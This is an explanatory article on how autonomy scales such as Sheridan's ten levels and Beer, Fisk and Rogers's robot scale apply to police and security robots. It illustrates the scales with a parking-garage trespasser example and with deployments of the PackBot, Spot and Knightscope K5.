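# Levels of autonomy for police and security robots

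## What does a robot's level of autonomy describe?

Levels of autonomy are steps on a scale that ranks the ways a person and a machine can divide a task. The scale runs from the person doing everything to the machine doing everything. Engineers, armed forces and carmakers each drew up such scales for their own equipment. Manufacturers, journalists and lawmakers now apply them, often loosely, to police and security robots. A level describes how much of a job the robot does before it needs a person again. It doesn't measure how useful the robot is or how much damage it could do, although the word "autonomous" tends to suggest both.

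### The machines

*Regulating Police Robots*, by the legal scholars Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, defines a robot as any mechanical object that senses the world, processes what it senses and acts on the world. This definition covers six quite different machines.

Bomb-disposal robots are small vehicles on wheels or tracks, often with a mechanical arm, that officers send toward a suspicious package or an armed person. American bomb squads have relied on ground robots since the 1980s, as Kelly reports in *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* (2025). Four-legged robots do similar work but can also climb stairs. The most common is Spot, a 75-pound machine from Boston Dynamics. More than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams (armed tactical units) in the United States and Canada use it.

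Wheeled patrol robots such as Knightscope's K5, a well-known American model, carry cameras and other sensors around parking garages, campuses and stations. New York kept a 400-pound patrol robot in its Times Square subway station for half of 2023, according to Governing's *The Rising Call for Regulating Police Robots*. Self-driving patrol cars are newer. In October 2025, the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office in Florida unveiled the Police Unmanned Ground vehicle (PUG), which has all-round cameras, a license-plate reader and a roof-launched drone, according to Axios' *Self-driving cop car could hit Miami streets soon* (2025). Police in Raleigh, North Carolina, are considering driverless cars on preset downtown routes, Wardwell and Wilkinson report in *Could Driverless Patrol Cars Be Next?* (2026).

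Some police forces also send drones to emergency calls, so officers can see the scene before they arrive. Chula Vista, California, began flying drones from the roof of its police headquarters in 2018, and they had responded to more than 16,000 calls by the time Isaacs and colleagues wrote. Fixed sentries watch a border or perimeter through cameras and other sensors, and some military models also carry a gun.

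### Automation, autonomy and control from a distance

Automation is a machine doing all or part of a task that a person would otherwise do. The definition in the textbook chapter *Automation* likewise covers a device that takes over a person's function "partially or fully". A license-plate reader, for example, automates only one small part of patrol work, reading plates.

A robot's level of autonomy describes how far it can pursue a goal without a person stepping in. One practical measure is "neglect tolerance", which the human-robot interaction survey text *Autonomy* describes as how long an operator can ignore the robot. A robot that needs constant steering has almost no neglect tolerance.

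Most bomb-disposal robots are teleoperated, which means a person steers their movements from a distance. A teleoperated robot may still do a little by itself while the person stays in control. Isaacs and colleagues give the examples of a robot that avoids a collision when its operator steers it at an obstacle, and one that helps with the grip when the operator wants to pick something up.

Under supervisory control, a person sets goals and watches while the robot handles the details. An officer might send a robot to the far end of a parking garage, follow its progress on a screen and call it back if something looks wrong. The interview study *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* draws the same contrast using the example of a delivery robot, which takes orders at intervals and works unattended between them. At higher levels of autonomy, an operator gives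 only a broad goal, such as patrolling a site overnight, and the robot can carry it out with nobody watching.

Supervising a robot still takes work. In the short essay *Automation*, Sheridan, the engineer behind the oldest of the scales, divides this work into six jobs: planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. For a patrol robot, these might mean choosing the route, entering it, watching the video, working out why the robot has stopped by a drain, driving it clear and changing the route for the next night. A police force that buys a more autonomous robot frees an officer from steering it but may have to find someone to do these other jobs.

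A level of autonomy describes a robot in a particular use, so a brochure that assigns one to the product alone is incomplete. Officers may teleoperate a robot on one call, supervise the same robot on the next and leave it to patrol alone at night. Kelly reports that Spot, which is sold mostly to industrial firms, can inspect equipment and look for gas leaks by itself. When police use Spot, operators guide it with a tablet while they watch its video feed, and they make the decisions.

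### Four functions

The work of a police robot consists of four functions: moving; detecting people, objects or events of interest; deciding on a response; and carrying out that response. A person or a machine may perform either of the last two.

A device can do some tasks autonomously and leave others to people. A video doorbell, for example, detects a visitor and sends a message to the owner's phone by itself, but the owner decides whether to answer and does the talking. A single autonomy level for the whole doorbell would be wrong about some of these tasks. Similarly, a patrol car could drive itself and read license plates automatically while officers made every decision about whom to stop.

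Scharre (2015) argues in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, an essay on military robots, that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless until the speaker names the task. A self-driving car picks its own way through traffic, but a passenger still picks the destination. According to the survey text *Autonomy*, the researchers Miller and Parasuraman similarly argue that levels work best when applied to each subtask, and that a level for a whole system is an average across its subtasks.

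Averaging the levels of a robot's functions can be very misleading. Suppose one armed robot drives itself but fires only on an officer's command, while another is steered by an officer but fires by itself. If moving and firing count equally, the two robots get the same average, though few people would find them equally acceptable. A function profile avoids this problem by giving a separate level for each function instead of one level for the robot. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* makes a similar recommendation for hospital robots. It recommends reporting four things separately, including what the robot can execute and who approves high-risk actions, because a single label would hide the differences.

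### Three families of scales

The oldest family of scales comes from work on undersea machines. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people control undersea vehicles from a distance, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. They wanted to work out how a human operator and a computer should share control, and their scale has ten levels, from a computer that gives no help to one that ignores the human altogether. Later researchers adapted the idea to air traffic control and manufacturing, according to *High-Level Teleoperation System for Aerial Exploration of Indoor Environments*.

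Military writers use a shorter set of terms. A person is "in the loop" if the machine must wait for their approval, "on the loop" if it acts unless they stop it, and "out of the loop" if it acts when nobody can intervene. These writers are concerned with control over a particular action, above all the use of a weapon.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks car driving systems from 0 to 5 by how much of the driving the system does and who has to take over when it cannot continue.

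None of the three frameworks was designed for policing, and each best fits a different function. Sheridan's levels mainly describe deciding, the loop terms carrying out an action, and the SAE levels moving. Calling a patrol car "Level 4" therefore describes its driving and doesn't specify what happens after its cameras pick out a person.

### Who grades police robots, and why

Sellers like high levels because autonomy promises to save labor. The October 2025 launch statement for the Miami car, Business Wire's *Miami-Dade Sheriff’s Office and Policing Lab Launch Nation’s First Autonomous Patrol Vehicle*, advertises "advanced autonomy" and calls the vehicle a "force multiplier". In Government Fleet's *PUG* (2026), Sean Malinowski of the Policing Lab, the nonprofit that developed the car, said it can run up to 22 hours a day, or about 8,000 hours of patrol a year. An officer works 2,000 hours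 a year, he said, of which perhaps 300 go to patrol. He also said that running the car costs about a third as much as an officer in a vehicle, and that the long-term aim is to run it without a driver at "Level 3 and Level 4".

All of this is projected, and the saving will appear only once nobody has to sit in the car. The local technology site Refresh Miami reported that a trained officer stays behind the wheel during the pilot and that the car was not yet active in the field. Adam Bry, chief executive of the drone maker Skydio, described a similar saving to Lawrence (2026) in *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take*, saying that autonomous flight could help police forces add drones without adding an operator for each one.

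Police forces address residents rather than buyers, and they tend to stress what the robot will not do. The Miami Herald described the new car as an additional tool for the sheriff's office, not a roving deputy that could pull drivers over. A partner at the Policing Lab told Refresh Miami that the car "cannot and will not pull over a vehicle or issue tickets". These statements can be true alongside the claims of autonomy made to buyers, because those claims concern moving and these concern carrying out a response. A function profile would make this distinction easy to see.

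Lawmakers and their advisers need limits that a court or an auditor can apply, but they have not agreed on what those limits should be. Governing describes three attempts. The Policing Project, a group at New York University's law school, would let robots move autonomously but require a human to oversee their interactions with people and be accountable for them. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill against weaponized robots, saying police must "sometimes use remotely operated robots to deploy less-lethal force". A New York bill would ban weaponized police robots and unarmed ones that "may potentially cause injury".

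Only the Policing Project's line has much to do with autonomy, and it distinguishes between functions instead of ranking whole robots. The New York line depends on injury and would apply to a robot at any level. Levels also "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes", and a rule-writer most needs to know who is responsible. David Kaber of North Carolina State University notes this among other criticisms, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*.

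### Autonomy, capability and harm

Capability is what a robot can do, such as open a door, see heat or recognize a license plate. Isaacs and colleagues treat it separately from autonomy, and police experience supports the distinction. Spot is very capable but has little autonomy when an officer controls it. Patrol robots often have more autonomy and less capability. Police in Dublin, Ohio, retired a K5 less than a year after putting it in a public parking garage, where it had produced no arrests or citations, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… cop out*. Arrests are a poor measure of a robot that cannot make them, and deterrence is harder to count, but the evidence for deterrence is also thin. Knightscope credited its K5 robots with a 46% fall in crime reports in Huntington Park, California. Isaacs and colleagues found little to support the claim, and the city's police chief conceded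 that there were few examples of arrests the robot had led to.

Autonomy is also a poor guide to harm. In 2016, Dallas police ended a standoff with a sniper by using a robot to detonate explosives beside him, the first time police had killed a suspect with a robot (Har and Lauer, *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*, 2022). The robot was a bomb-disposal model, which people largely steer by remote control. In Lubbock, Texas, in 2024, officers used a robot to spray tear gas into a room and then, when the suspect ran out, drove it on top of him to pin him down. Both robots would rank near the bottom of any autonomy scale. Low autonomy is not dangerous in itself, but the robots that hurt people are the ones police steer, because police use those robots to apply force.

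Scharre makes the same distinction by comparing a land mine with a toaster. Both run on simple mechanical switches, and neither needs a person once someone has set it, so they have the same relation to a human controller. The land mine is more dangerous only because of its task.

A patrol robot is more likely to cause harm through its cameras. Guariglia (2021), in *Police Robots Are Not a Selfie Opportunity*, written for the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, dismissed the image of robots with gun arms and warned about privacy instead. Autonomy matters to this kind of harm because it lets a robot patrol for more hours. A car that patrols on its own for 8,000 hours a year will record far more license plates than the same car operated by an officer who can spare 300 hours.

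## How does Sheridan's ten-level scale work?

Sheridan's scale ranks ten ways a person and a computer can share a single decision. Sheridan and Verplank drew it up at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) between March 1977 and June 1978, under a contract with the US Navy. The scale fills three pages of their 188-page report on underwater robots, but later authors usually reprint a much shorter version.

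### The problem on the seabed

Around 1970, divers still moved and handled tools underwater better than any vehicle with a mechanical arm. But they were reaching the limits of how deep they could work, and commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at an alarming rate. A crewed submersible could go deeper, but its pressure hull and life-support equipment made it far more expensive than a similar vehicle steered from the surface. Operators on the surface, however, could see little through the cameras in murky water, and they had to work with slow, clumsy mechanical arms and with delay and noise on the link.

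A robot that did the whole job alone would have avoided most of this, but Sheridan and Verplank thought it was out of reach because nobody yet had such devices or knew how to build them. According to Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Sheridan and Verplank instead suggested automating part of the work in steps and using supervisory control.

T. L. Brooks was building a system of this kind in the same MIT laboratory. To teach a mechanical arm to take a nut off a bolt, an operator moved the arm into position and pressed buttons to record each command. The arm gripped the nut, turned it half a circle and pulled. Resistance above a set level meant the nut was still on the thread, so the arm let go and started again. Once the nut came free, the arm put it in a box. The operator could take over at any time by pulling the control stick, and a stop button halted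 everything.

Sheridan and Verplank predicted that better computers would replace some human functions and place heavier demands on others, so that the need for good communication between person and computer would "increase, not diminish".

### From three pages to ten lines

According to its title, the 1978 table's levels apply to "a single elemental decisive step", meaning one decision that a person and a computer make between them. The table describes each level and lists what the human and the computer do in separate columns, with arrows showing which step triggers which. The columns draw on six elements: requesting options, getting options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the human about it. At level 1, the human gets the options, selects one and starts the action. At higher levels, the computer takes over some of this work, and the two also have to interact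 by requesting, approving and telling.

The familiar short list describes only what the computer does and has no columns or arrows. Its usual source is *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). A paraphrase follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action |
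| 2 | Sets out all the options |
| 3 | Cuts the options down to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts without asking, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts without asking, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts without asking, and informs the person only if it decides to |
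| 10 | Decides everything and acts alone, ignoring the person |

Level 4 is the first level at which the computer proposes a single action, which the person can accept or reject, instead of leaving the person to choose from a list. The person still has full authority. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a review that applies the scale to farm robots, says that the human can always choose a different action at level 4.

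At level 5 the computer also carries out the action, but only if the person approves it. If the person doesn't answer because they are busy, doubtful or out of the room, the computer doesn't act.

At level 6, the computer announces what it will do, then acts unless the person objects in time. How much this differs from level 5 depends on how long the person has to object. In the original 1978 version, the computer informed the human "in plenty of time to stop it". The short list specifies only that the time is restricted, so a warning of two seconds or two minutes would qualify.

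At level 7, the person can no longer veto an action. The system always reports afterward what it did, and the person can then try to correct it. Losing the veto matters more when the action cannot be undone.

According to the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020), the American Bureau of Shipping, which sets standards for ships, condensed Sheridan's levels further into four bands: manual (level 1), smart (2 to 5), semi-autonomy (6 and 7) and autonomy (8 to 10). The boundary between levels 5 and 6 is well placed, because level 6 is where the machine starts to act unless a person objects. But the semi-autonomy band combines level 6, where a person can veto the action, with level 7, where the machine informs the person only after acting. The bureau describes both as having a "human in the loop". The military definition of that phrase requires the machine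 to wait for approval, which it does at level 5 but not at level 6 or 7.

Other versions change the numbering. PetroWiki's *Levels of automation*, a page from the Society of Petroleum Engineers, gives a "revised" scale with eight levels. Its levels 5, 6 and 7 match the usual ones, but at its level 8 the computer does everything autonomously. On the ten-level list, a computer at level 8 must still say what it did if someone asks. A claim that a robot operates at level 8 is therefore ambiguous unless the speaker names the version.

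### One order to a trespasser

Suppose a robot is patrolling a parking garage that closes at midnight. At two in the morning, its cameras show someone standing near the stairs, and an officer at a police station is watching the video. The decision is whether to tell the person to leave, and the action is giving that order through the robot's loudspeaker.

| Level | What happens | Result if the officer does nothing |
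|---|---|---|
| 1 | The officer notices the person, decides to tell them to leave and speaks through the loudspeaker | No order |
| 4 | The robot recommends an order to leave; the officer gives it or does something else | No order |
| 5 | The robot recommends the order and plays a recording of it if the officer presses "approve" | No order |
| 6 | The robot announces that it will play the recording in 15 seconds and shows a "cancel" button | The robot gives the order |
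| 7 | The robot plays the recording, then sends the officer a report and a video clip | The robot has already given the order |
| 10 | The robot decides whether to give the order and gives it, without consulting or informing anyone | The robot gives the order, and the officer may never know |

Suppose the person by the stairs is a cleaner finishing a late shift. At level 5 an officer who recognizes the uniform doesn't press the button, and the cleaner never learns that the robot took them for a trespasser. At level 6 the officer has to recognize the uniform within 15 seconds to stop the order. At level 7 the cleaner hears the order whatever the officer thinks, though the officer can then apologize over the loudspeaker. At level 10 the cleaner may complain to a police station where nobody knows about the incident.

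The seemingly small difference between levels 4 and 5 matters more in police work than it would for an undersea arm. An officer who speaks to the person directly can ask a question first, or hear that the person is drunk or lost and respond differently. An officer who approves a recorded order is spared the effort of speaking but loses the chance to adapt the words, which are the same every time.

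### A level for each stage

The garage example began after the robot had detected someone. A machine can also do this detection well or badly, but the ten levels hardly cover it. Parasuraman and colleagues addressed this by dividing a task into four stages that can each have their own level of automation.

Acquiring information means sensing and recording it. At a low level of automation, a camera might turn toward movement. At a higher level, the system also sorts what it finds, as when an air traffic control system ranks aircraft by priority for the controller.

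Analyzing information means combining it or using it to predict something. In the garage, software might check a face or badge against the staff list, or predict whether the person is heading for the exit.

Selecting a decision means choosing among possible responses, such as giving the order, waiting or sending an officer. Sheridan's ten levels describe this stage best.

Acting means carrying out the choice. Automation at this stage can be very ordinary, such as a photocopier that staples the pages so its user doesn't have to.

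These stages only partly match the functions of a police robot. Detecting covers both acquisition and analysis, while deciding on a response and carrying it out correspond to one stage each. Moving has no stage of its own because it is a separate task that involves all four. A robot driving down a ramp has to sense the ramp, work out where the edges are, choose a path and turn its wheels.

The National Academies show that the classification society Bureau Veritas uses almost the same four headings for ships. At its "human delegated" degree, the system acquires the information, analyzes it and starts the action, but a human holds the authority to decide and must confirm. The garage robot and the officer divide the work the same way at level 5. The four entries show that the officer's decision rests entirely on information the machine has gathered and interpreted, which the number 5 alone does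 not show.

For each stage, the model describes a continuum from fully manual to fully automatic but gives little detail about the levels in between. As a result, two engineers could agree that a robot analyzes information at a "medium" level yet have different machines in mind.

### Choosing a level

Parasuraman and colleagues also wanted to help designers decide how much to automate. In their view, automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A designer using their method picks a provisional level for each stage, then asks how a person working with that system would perform.

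The primary criteria in this method are the effects on the person. The designer considers mental workload, situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on and what is likely to happen next), complacency (the habit of not checking a machine that is usually right), and the loss of skills that the person no longer practices. If the provisional level does badly on any of these, the designer changes it and tries again.

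The secondary criteria include how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its decisions and actions might be. Parasuraman and colleagues treat the risk of a decision as the probability of an error multiplied by the severity of its consequences. Suppose the garage robot challenges 20 people a week and one in ten has a right to be there, so it gives two mistaken orders a week. If each one only briefly annoys someone, the police might accept level 6. If the robot also locks the exit, it would wrongly shut two people a week in the garage at the same error rate, and the police would have good reason to insist on level 5 or lower.

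This reasoning supports automating much of the acquisition and analysis of information when the machine is reliable, and being more cautious about automating decisions when errors have serious consequences. The paper makes an exception for emergencies in which a person has no time to respond. Someone standing in a closed garage rarely poses such an emergency, so speed alone is a poor reason to take the decision away from the officer.

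### A scale made for robots

Sheridan's levels describe how a person and a computer reach a decision, and they fit someone at a workstation better than someone steering a machine around a building. In 2014 the psychologists Jenay Beer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers published a ten-level scale designed for robots. They defined autonomy as the extent to which a robot can sense its surroundings, plan and act toward a goal without outside control. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* takes its definition of robot autonomy from their work.

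Each level of the scale assigns sensing, planning and acting to the person, the robot or both. These three functions come from an older model of how to program robots. Sensing corresponds to acquiring information, planning to analyzing it and making a choice, and acting to carrying out that choice.

| Level | Name | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manual | The person does everything |
| 2 | Teleoperation | The person senses and plans; the robot helps with the action, for instance by gripping |
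| 3 | Assisted teleoperation | The person steers; the robot steps in when needed, for instance to avoid a collision |
| 4 | Batch processing | The person sets the goal and the plan; the robot carries it out |
| 5 | Decision support | Both work on plans; the person chooses one and the robot carries it out |
| 6 | Shared control, human initiative | The robot does the task; the person watches and may step in with new goals |
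| 7 | Shared control, robot initiative | The robot does the task and asks for help if it has difficulty |
| 8 | Executive control | The person gives a broad goal; the robot does the rest |
| 9 | Supervisory control | The robot does the task while a person watches continuously and can override it |
| 10 | Full autonomy | The robot does everything without a person |

The lower half of this scale is more useful for police robots than the lower half of Sheridan's. On this scale, a bomb-disposal robot that helps its operator grip a package is at level 2, and one that stops itself from hitting a wall is at level 3. Sheridan's scale can describe a robot's decision to brake, but it has no level for a machine that a person steers with occasional help.

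The upper half of the robot scale is vaguer than Sheridan's for a decision like the one in the garage. It has no countdown and doesn't distinguish between reporting every action and reporting only on request. A robot that waits 15 seconds before ordering someone out and one that gives the order at once could both count as supervisory control if an officer is watching and can override them. The scale also includes both analysis and decision in planning, so it doesn't clearly separate judging that someone is a trespasser from deciding to order them out. A police force might well want to automate the judgment but leave the decision to an officer.

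The order of the top levels is also open to question. Supervisory control ranks above executive control, even though supervisory control requires someone to watch continuously and executive control may not. If the levels were ranked by neglect tolerance, which is how long an operator can ignore the robot, the two would swap places.

The same level number means different things on the two scales. At Sheridan's level 7, the garage robot gives the order and then reports it, while at level 7 on the robot scale, it patrols the garage by itself and calls the officer if it has trouble.

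Beer, Fisk and Rogers advised designers to consider how critical a task is, who is accountable for it and what environment the robot will work in before choosing a level, but the levels rank only how the work is divided. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* argues that precise definitions of robot autonomy have mostly measured human involvement along one dimension, while other fields have richer accounts of autonomy.

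### How far the ten levels go

Sheridan's scale covers one decision at a time, as the title of the 1978 table shows, but dealing with a trespasser takes several. The robot must determine whether a shape is a person, whether that person has permission to be there, and whether to order them to leave. If the person stays, a human or a machine must decide whether to repeat the order or call for help. The same robot could identify people at level 10, give orders at level 6 and recommend sending officers at level 4. The British code of practice for uncrewed boats, which the National Academies reproduce, likewise allows levels of control to differ between functions aboard one vessel.

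Johnson and colleagues point out that almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough. A motion sensor wired to a loudspeaker that says "Please leave" has almost no intelligence, but it would reach level 10 for that one decision. They think researchers used the scale well beyond its purpose when they began applying it to whole teams of people and machines. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected".

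Averaging levels to get a single number for a whole robot is also misleading. The levels are ranks, so the distance between levels 5 and 6 need not equal the distance between 8 and 9. A robot at level 2 for one decision and level 10 for another has an average of 6. At level 6, a human has a limited time to veto an action before the robot carries it out, but neither of this robot's decisions works that way.

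Even for a single decision, the scale mixes the question of who decides with the question of what the person is told. Levels 1 to 6 mostly concern who decides. From level 7 up, the computer acts without asking, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what it tells the person. These three levels are the same for the cleaner in the garage, because the robot gives the same order without asking permission in each. Similarly, the two highest degrees in Bureau Veritas' scheme for ships assign all four stages to the system and differ only in whether it always informs a human or does so only in an emergency.

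Reporting is important in police work because officers may have to answer a complaint or explain an incident in court, but it should have a separate scale. The short list has no level for a robot that offers a 15-second veto and then keeps no record of whether it went ahead. A footnote to the 1978 table allowed for other combinations, and Johnson and colleagues used it to construct a version of level 6 in which the computer reports only on request.

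The order of the levels can also mislead at the lower end, where the computer seems only to help. Johnson and colleagues observe that a computer that filters the options may have more influence than its level suggests if the person has no other way to learn what the options are. Suppose the garage robot works at level 3 and lets the officer choose between ordering the person to leave and sending a patrol car. The officer makes the decision, but the software has already excluded the option of asking whether the person needs help.

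Level 6 gives a person limited time to veto the robot's action, but a veto works only if the person is watching, understands what is about to happen and has some way to stop it. Johnson and colleagues note that the 1978 table implies a power to stop the action but doesn't list stopping among its elements, although Brooks's mechanical arm had a stop button. An officer responsible for one garage might use a 15-second veto well, while one responsible for 12 might miss most of the warnings, even though all 12 robots would still be at level 6.

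The scale can still be useful for a single, clearly described decision. According to an article on SKYbrary, an online aviation safety library, whether an operator should stay "in the loop" is really a question of which level to use. The article places the decision aids then reaching air traffic controllers at levels 2 to 5, which is more informative than calling them "automated" or "not automated". A police force could describe a robot's loudspeaker in the same way.

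Sheridan's scale doesn't measure how serious a robot's action is or how accurate the robot is, so a police force would have to assess both separately. A robot that gives a spoken order unless an officer objects within 15 seconds has the same level as one that fires pepper spray unless an officer objects in that time. Two robots that give orders first and report afterwards are both at level 7, even if one is wrong about one person in two and the other about one in ten thousand.

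## How do the levels grade patrol robots and bomb robots?

Isaacs and colleagues sort police robots using terms from Beer, Fisk and Rogers's scale of robot autonomy, but they leave out its ten level numbers and treat autonomy as a spectrum. Most bomb-disposal robots are at the low end, under teleoperation, though some also offer "assisted teleoperation" or "action support", which is help with part of a task such as gripping. "Shared" or "supervisory" control comes next, and "executive control" is at the high end. Their example of executive control is an unsupervised patrol, and they cite the Knightscope K5.

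The legal scholars rank executive control above supervisory control, as a ranking by neglect tolerance would. But they treat shared and supervisory control as one class, so they give the same grade to a robot that calls for help when it gets stuck and one that an officer watches all night.

A single robot may fall at several points on the autonomy spectrum, depending on what it is doing. A bomb-disposal robot is the easiest to grade because it has the fewest ways of working.

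### A bomb-disposal robot

The New York City Police Department (NYPD) uses the PackBot 525, a 58-pound tracked robot with a jointed arm that can lift up to 44 pounds. The NYPD's *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026), a policy document that city law requires, covers this robot, a smaller tracked one and Spot.

An operator at the scene watches live video and uses a handheld controller to steer the PackBot and direct each movement of its arm, so its movement counts as teleoperation. The operator also does the detecting, by interpreting the pictures and sound the robot sends back. Officers decide what to do and act through the robot, for example by lifting a package or talking to someone over its speaker. The NYPD bans weapons on these robots, although Dallas police used a bomb-disposal robot to deliver explosives in 2016.

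The NYPD says its robots can carry gas and radiation detectors, but it doesn't say whether the detectors raise an alarm themselves or only display readings. An alarm would be a small amount of automated detection. The NYPD also lists signal loss as a possible cause of falls, but it doesn't explain what a robot does after losing its signal. If a PackBot loses its radio link inside a building, nobody can control it until the link returns, so it matters whether it stops or tries to drive back.

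### Spot, mode by mode

Spot's operator sets a direction with joysticks, and the robot balances and places its own feet. Even in its most manual mode, Spot therefore controls more of its own movement than a PackBot does, although both count as teleoperated.

Other modes raise Spot's level. The New York City Department of Investigation (2024) reviewed the manufacturer's guides and the police purchase records in *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report*. It found obstacle detection, an arm that can open doors "semi-autonomously" and Autowalk, which lets Spot repeat a route an operator has taught it.

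| Mode | Division of work | Approximate level on the robot scale |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick, obstacle detection off | The operator steers; Spot balances and steps | 2, teleoperation |
| Joystick, obstacle detection on | The operator steers; Spot tries to avoid obstacles | 3, assisted teleoperation |
| Semi-autonomous door opening | The operator picks the door; the arm does much of the work | 4, batch processing, for this task only |
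| Autowalk | The operator teaches a route; Spot walks it | 4, batch processing |

The grade for the door is the least certain of these, and Isaacs and colleagues might call that task action support. Autowalk could also rank higher if Spot handled problems along the route by itself.

In 2021 the NYPD leased a basic Spot. In 2023 it bought two of a more advanced model, which came with unlimited use of Autowalk, and added an arm to each. Under the 2026 policy, however, operators steer the robots manually and direct each arm movement, and they may not use the robots for routine patrol. This policy keeps Spot at level 2 or 3 in New York, although the robots can do more. The NYPD doesn't specify whether it has disabled the other modes. Officers must log the date, time, location, purpose, operator and authorizing member for each deployment, but not the mode, so an auditor with only those entries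 could not tell what level the robot had worked at.

People perform the other three functions when police use Spot. Kelly reports that police in Hyannis, Massachusetts, sent Spot to corner a man who had taken his mother hostage at knifepoint and fired at officers, and then used tear gas. The NYPD forbids using its robots to immobilize a suspect, which might well rule out the same tactic in New York. The function profile would be the same in both places because it records who makes the decision but not what they are allowed to decide.

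### The Knightscope K5

The K5 stands a little over five feet tall and travels at up to three miles an hour. It drives itself and returns to its charger without help. The Department of Investigation calls it "fully autonomous", and Isaacs and colleagues classify its unsupervised patrols as executive control.

Police and company documents suggest a lower level for movement. *The Autonomous Security Force*, Knightscope's main sales page, offers "custom patrol paths", and the NYPD said its K5 followed a pre-programmed route. If people choose the route and the robot only drives it, this is batch processing, level 4, the same as Spot on Autowalk. Knightscope also advertises robots that move toward a signal from another camera, which is closer to executive control, level 8. A buyer would need to know which of these the robot will do.

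Detection varies even more between customers. In Huntington Park, California, the K5 automatically compared faces and license plates with police databases and alerted officers when it found a match, according to *What the Watchbot Sees*, a summary of records that journalists obtained from the city. In New York, the K5 was mostly a moving camera with a call button. The NYPD said it used no facial recognition or video analytics, apart from heat sensors that warned of dangerously high temperatures and cameras that helped it avoid obstacles.

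*Meet the Autonomous Security Force* (Li, 2026), by Knightscope's founder and chief executive, sets out the company's own seven-level scale in explaining who decides on a response. At level 1, robots and fixed sensors detect activity. At level 2, software sorts the alerts and closes routine ones. At level 3, the machines coordinate with each other and can play an automated warning. Human analysts check whatever remains at level 4, and a supervisor makes the decisions at level 5. Guards respond at level 6 and police at level 7.

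Knightscope's levels rank how far an incident has escalated, so human involvement rises with the number. At level 7, police officers are handling the incident. On Sheridan's scale, human involvement falls as the number rises, and by level 7 a computer makes the decision without asking anybody.

Li says that people verify every event the machines escalate, but the software chooses which events to escalate. Knightscope claims that its software automatically closes the 90% of events that don't matter, and closing an alert is a decision to do nothing. The company also says it logs every decision, so this step resembles Sheridan's level 8, where the computer acts without asking and a person finds out only by looking. If the software wrongly closes the alert for a real break-in, no analyst will get the chance to verify it. Knightscope gives no error rate with the 90% figure.

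Together, the documents give these function profiles:

| Function | PackBot, New York police | Spot, New York police | K5, as Knightscope advertises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Operator steers | Operator steers; Spot steps and may avoid obstacles | Robot drives a route that people set, and may reposition itself |
| Detecting | Operator, from video and sound; automatic sensor alarms undocumented | Operator, from video and sound; automatic sensor alarms undocumented | Machine detects people, devices and plates; accuracy undocumented |
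| Deciding on a response | Officers | Officers | Software closes routine alerts and triggers warnings; people decide the rest |
| Carrying it out | Officers, partly through the robot | Officers, partly through the robot | Machine plays warnings; guards and police do the rest |

The K5 has by far the highest levels of the three. It also has the most public record of disappointing its customers.

### How the patrol robots performed

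In August 2026 the nonprofit outlet Proof News counted at least 21 American security-robot deployments since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. The findings appeared in 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*. Knightscope had the most contracts and most of the cancellations.

Thirteen out of 21 is not a reliable failure rate, because the reporters contacted contract holders and searched news articles, and a canceled robot is more likely to make the news than one that stays in service. Knightscope claims 434 clients, though many of them may have only its emergency phones or fixed cameras. One casino operator alone had Knightscope robots at ten properties by September 2024, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Knightscope deploys security robots at casino and international airport* (2024). Programs also end for reasons unrelated to performance. Salem, Oregon, stopped using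 three robots from another company, Daxbot, after a three-month trial in a parking garage, and a city spokesperson said there was no further funding.

Three of the Knightscope cases have enough detail to show which function fell short, or at least which one is in doubt.

The K5 patrolled a parking garage in Dublin, Ohio, from July 25, 2025, to May 12, 2026, and did not identify a single criminal incident, according to *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year* (Vugrincic, 2026). *Ohio Police Fire Robocop for Helping Make Zero Arrests* (Landymore) adds that it never spotted anything that needed a police response. The city had also paid for a second robot, meant for a park, that never went into service. The whole trial cost $67,548 after a refund from Knightscope.

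A blank record could mean that the robot missed incidents or that there were none to find, perhaps because its presence deterred them. Telling these possibilities apart would require a separate count of incidents in the garage before and during the trial. The city said only that the robot "did not fully meet our operational needs".

San Antonio International Airport gave its K5 a narrower job. Staff often set off door alarms in secured areas by accident, and federal rules require a response each time. When the city council approved the contract, the San Antonio Report wrote that the robot was to go to the door and let someone in the command center see the badge of the person there through its camera. The command center employee would then judge whether the badge holder had clearance.

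An airport spokesperson told Proof News that the robot had trouble finding its way and didn't respond efficiently when a door alarm sounded. It also struggled with badge scanning and communication. The Star-Telegram's *Airport's robot failure, sheriff's car crash topped this week's news*, a partly AI-generated roundup from May 2026, also reports unreliable video and audio. The airport sent the robot back after a one-month test in 2024 and refused to pay the $21,000 annual fee.

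The faulty video also interfered with a task that the plan had left to a person. An official in the command center cannot check a badge that the camera doesn't show clearly. The official still formally made the decision, but depended on the robot for all the information needed to make it.

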